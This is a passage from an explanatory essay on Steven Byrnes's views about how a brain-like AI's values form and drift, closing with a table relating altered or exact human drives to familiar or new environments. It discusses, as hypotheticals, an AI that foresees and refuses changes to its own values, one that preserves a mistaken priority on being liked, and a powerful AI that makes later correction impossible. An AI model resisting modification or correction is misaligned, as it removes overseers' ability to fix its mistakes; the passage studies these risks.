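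A developer can make part of *V* immune to further learning, but the AI may still misinterpret it in new situations. Suppose the AI has a fixed aversion to torture, which it learned from cases involving human bodies, and then meets a mind that runs on a computer. If the aversion doesn't apply to that mind, the AI may let someone torture it. If the aversion applies too broadly, the AI may refuse to let the mind do anything difficult. The AI can't correct either mistake, because further learning can't change the aversion.

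Byrnes finds both choices unacceptable but leans towards letting values drift, since human societies have always done so. An AI that opposes torture can also foresee that some change to itself would lead it to accept torture, and refuse the change. If its job is to think about the future and advise people rather than act alone, it will have time to think before some of the most disruptive technology arrives. This wouldn't prevent every change in its values, because thinking hard about philosophy can alter someone's values without any new technology.

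Foresight protects whatever values the AI has when it looks ahead. If the developer set one threshold slightly wrong and produced an AI like Phoebe, who cares more about being liked than about how others are doing, the AI might preserve that priority just as carefully.

Byrnes has also suggested a more relaxed attitude, which *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* calls a cop-out. We are generally happy to leave the future to the next generation, even though we don't know what they will want. We could similarly give AIs social and moral drives that we approve of, then accept as good whatever they come to want after learning and reflection. The developer would no longer need to predict *V*, as long as the drives and the learning process were sound.

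One reader answered that we can trust our descendants with the future only because they haven't been able to ruin it permanently. Later generations could correct an earlier one's mistake, but a powerful AI might make that impossible. Byrnes agrees that the plan would stake everything on one attempt, and defends it only as possibly the least bad option available. We also approve of ordinary human upbringing because we have seen how it usually turns out. Once a developer edits the drives, we have less reason to trust the process, because nobody has seen the results of the edited version.

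An AI could have exact or altered copies of human drives, and it could learn in new surroundings or in familiar ones, like those in which people have grown up, including a human body and the company of others with similar power. An ordinary child has exact human drives and familiar surroundings, while the AI Byrnes has in mind would have neither.

| Drives | Environment | Which reading applies | What the developer can infer from people |
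|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | Familiar | The reproduction reading | The usual range of human character, including some cruelty and rivalry |
| Exact copy | New | The reproduction reading, but only as far as values have stayed the same when people's surroundings changed | Parental love and friendship have lasted through large changes, but people's wishes and the limits of their concern have moved |
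| Altered | Familiar | The design reading for the altered drives and their side effects, and the reproduction reading for the rest | Small changes are easier to judge if some people already have unusually weak or strong versions of the drive |
| Altered | New | Mainly the design reading | Useful ideas and warnings, but no example of the whole design working |
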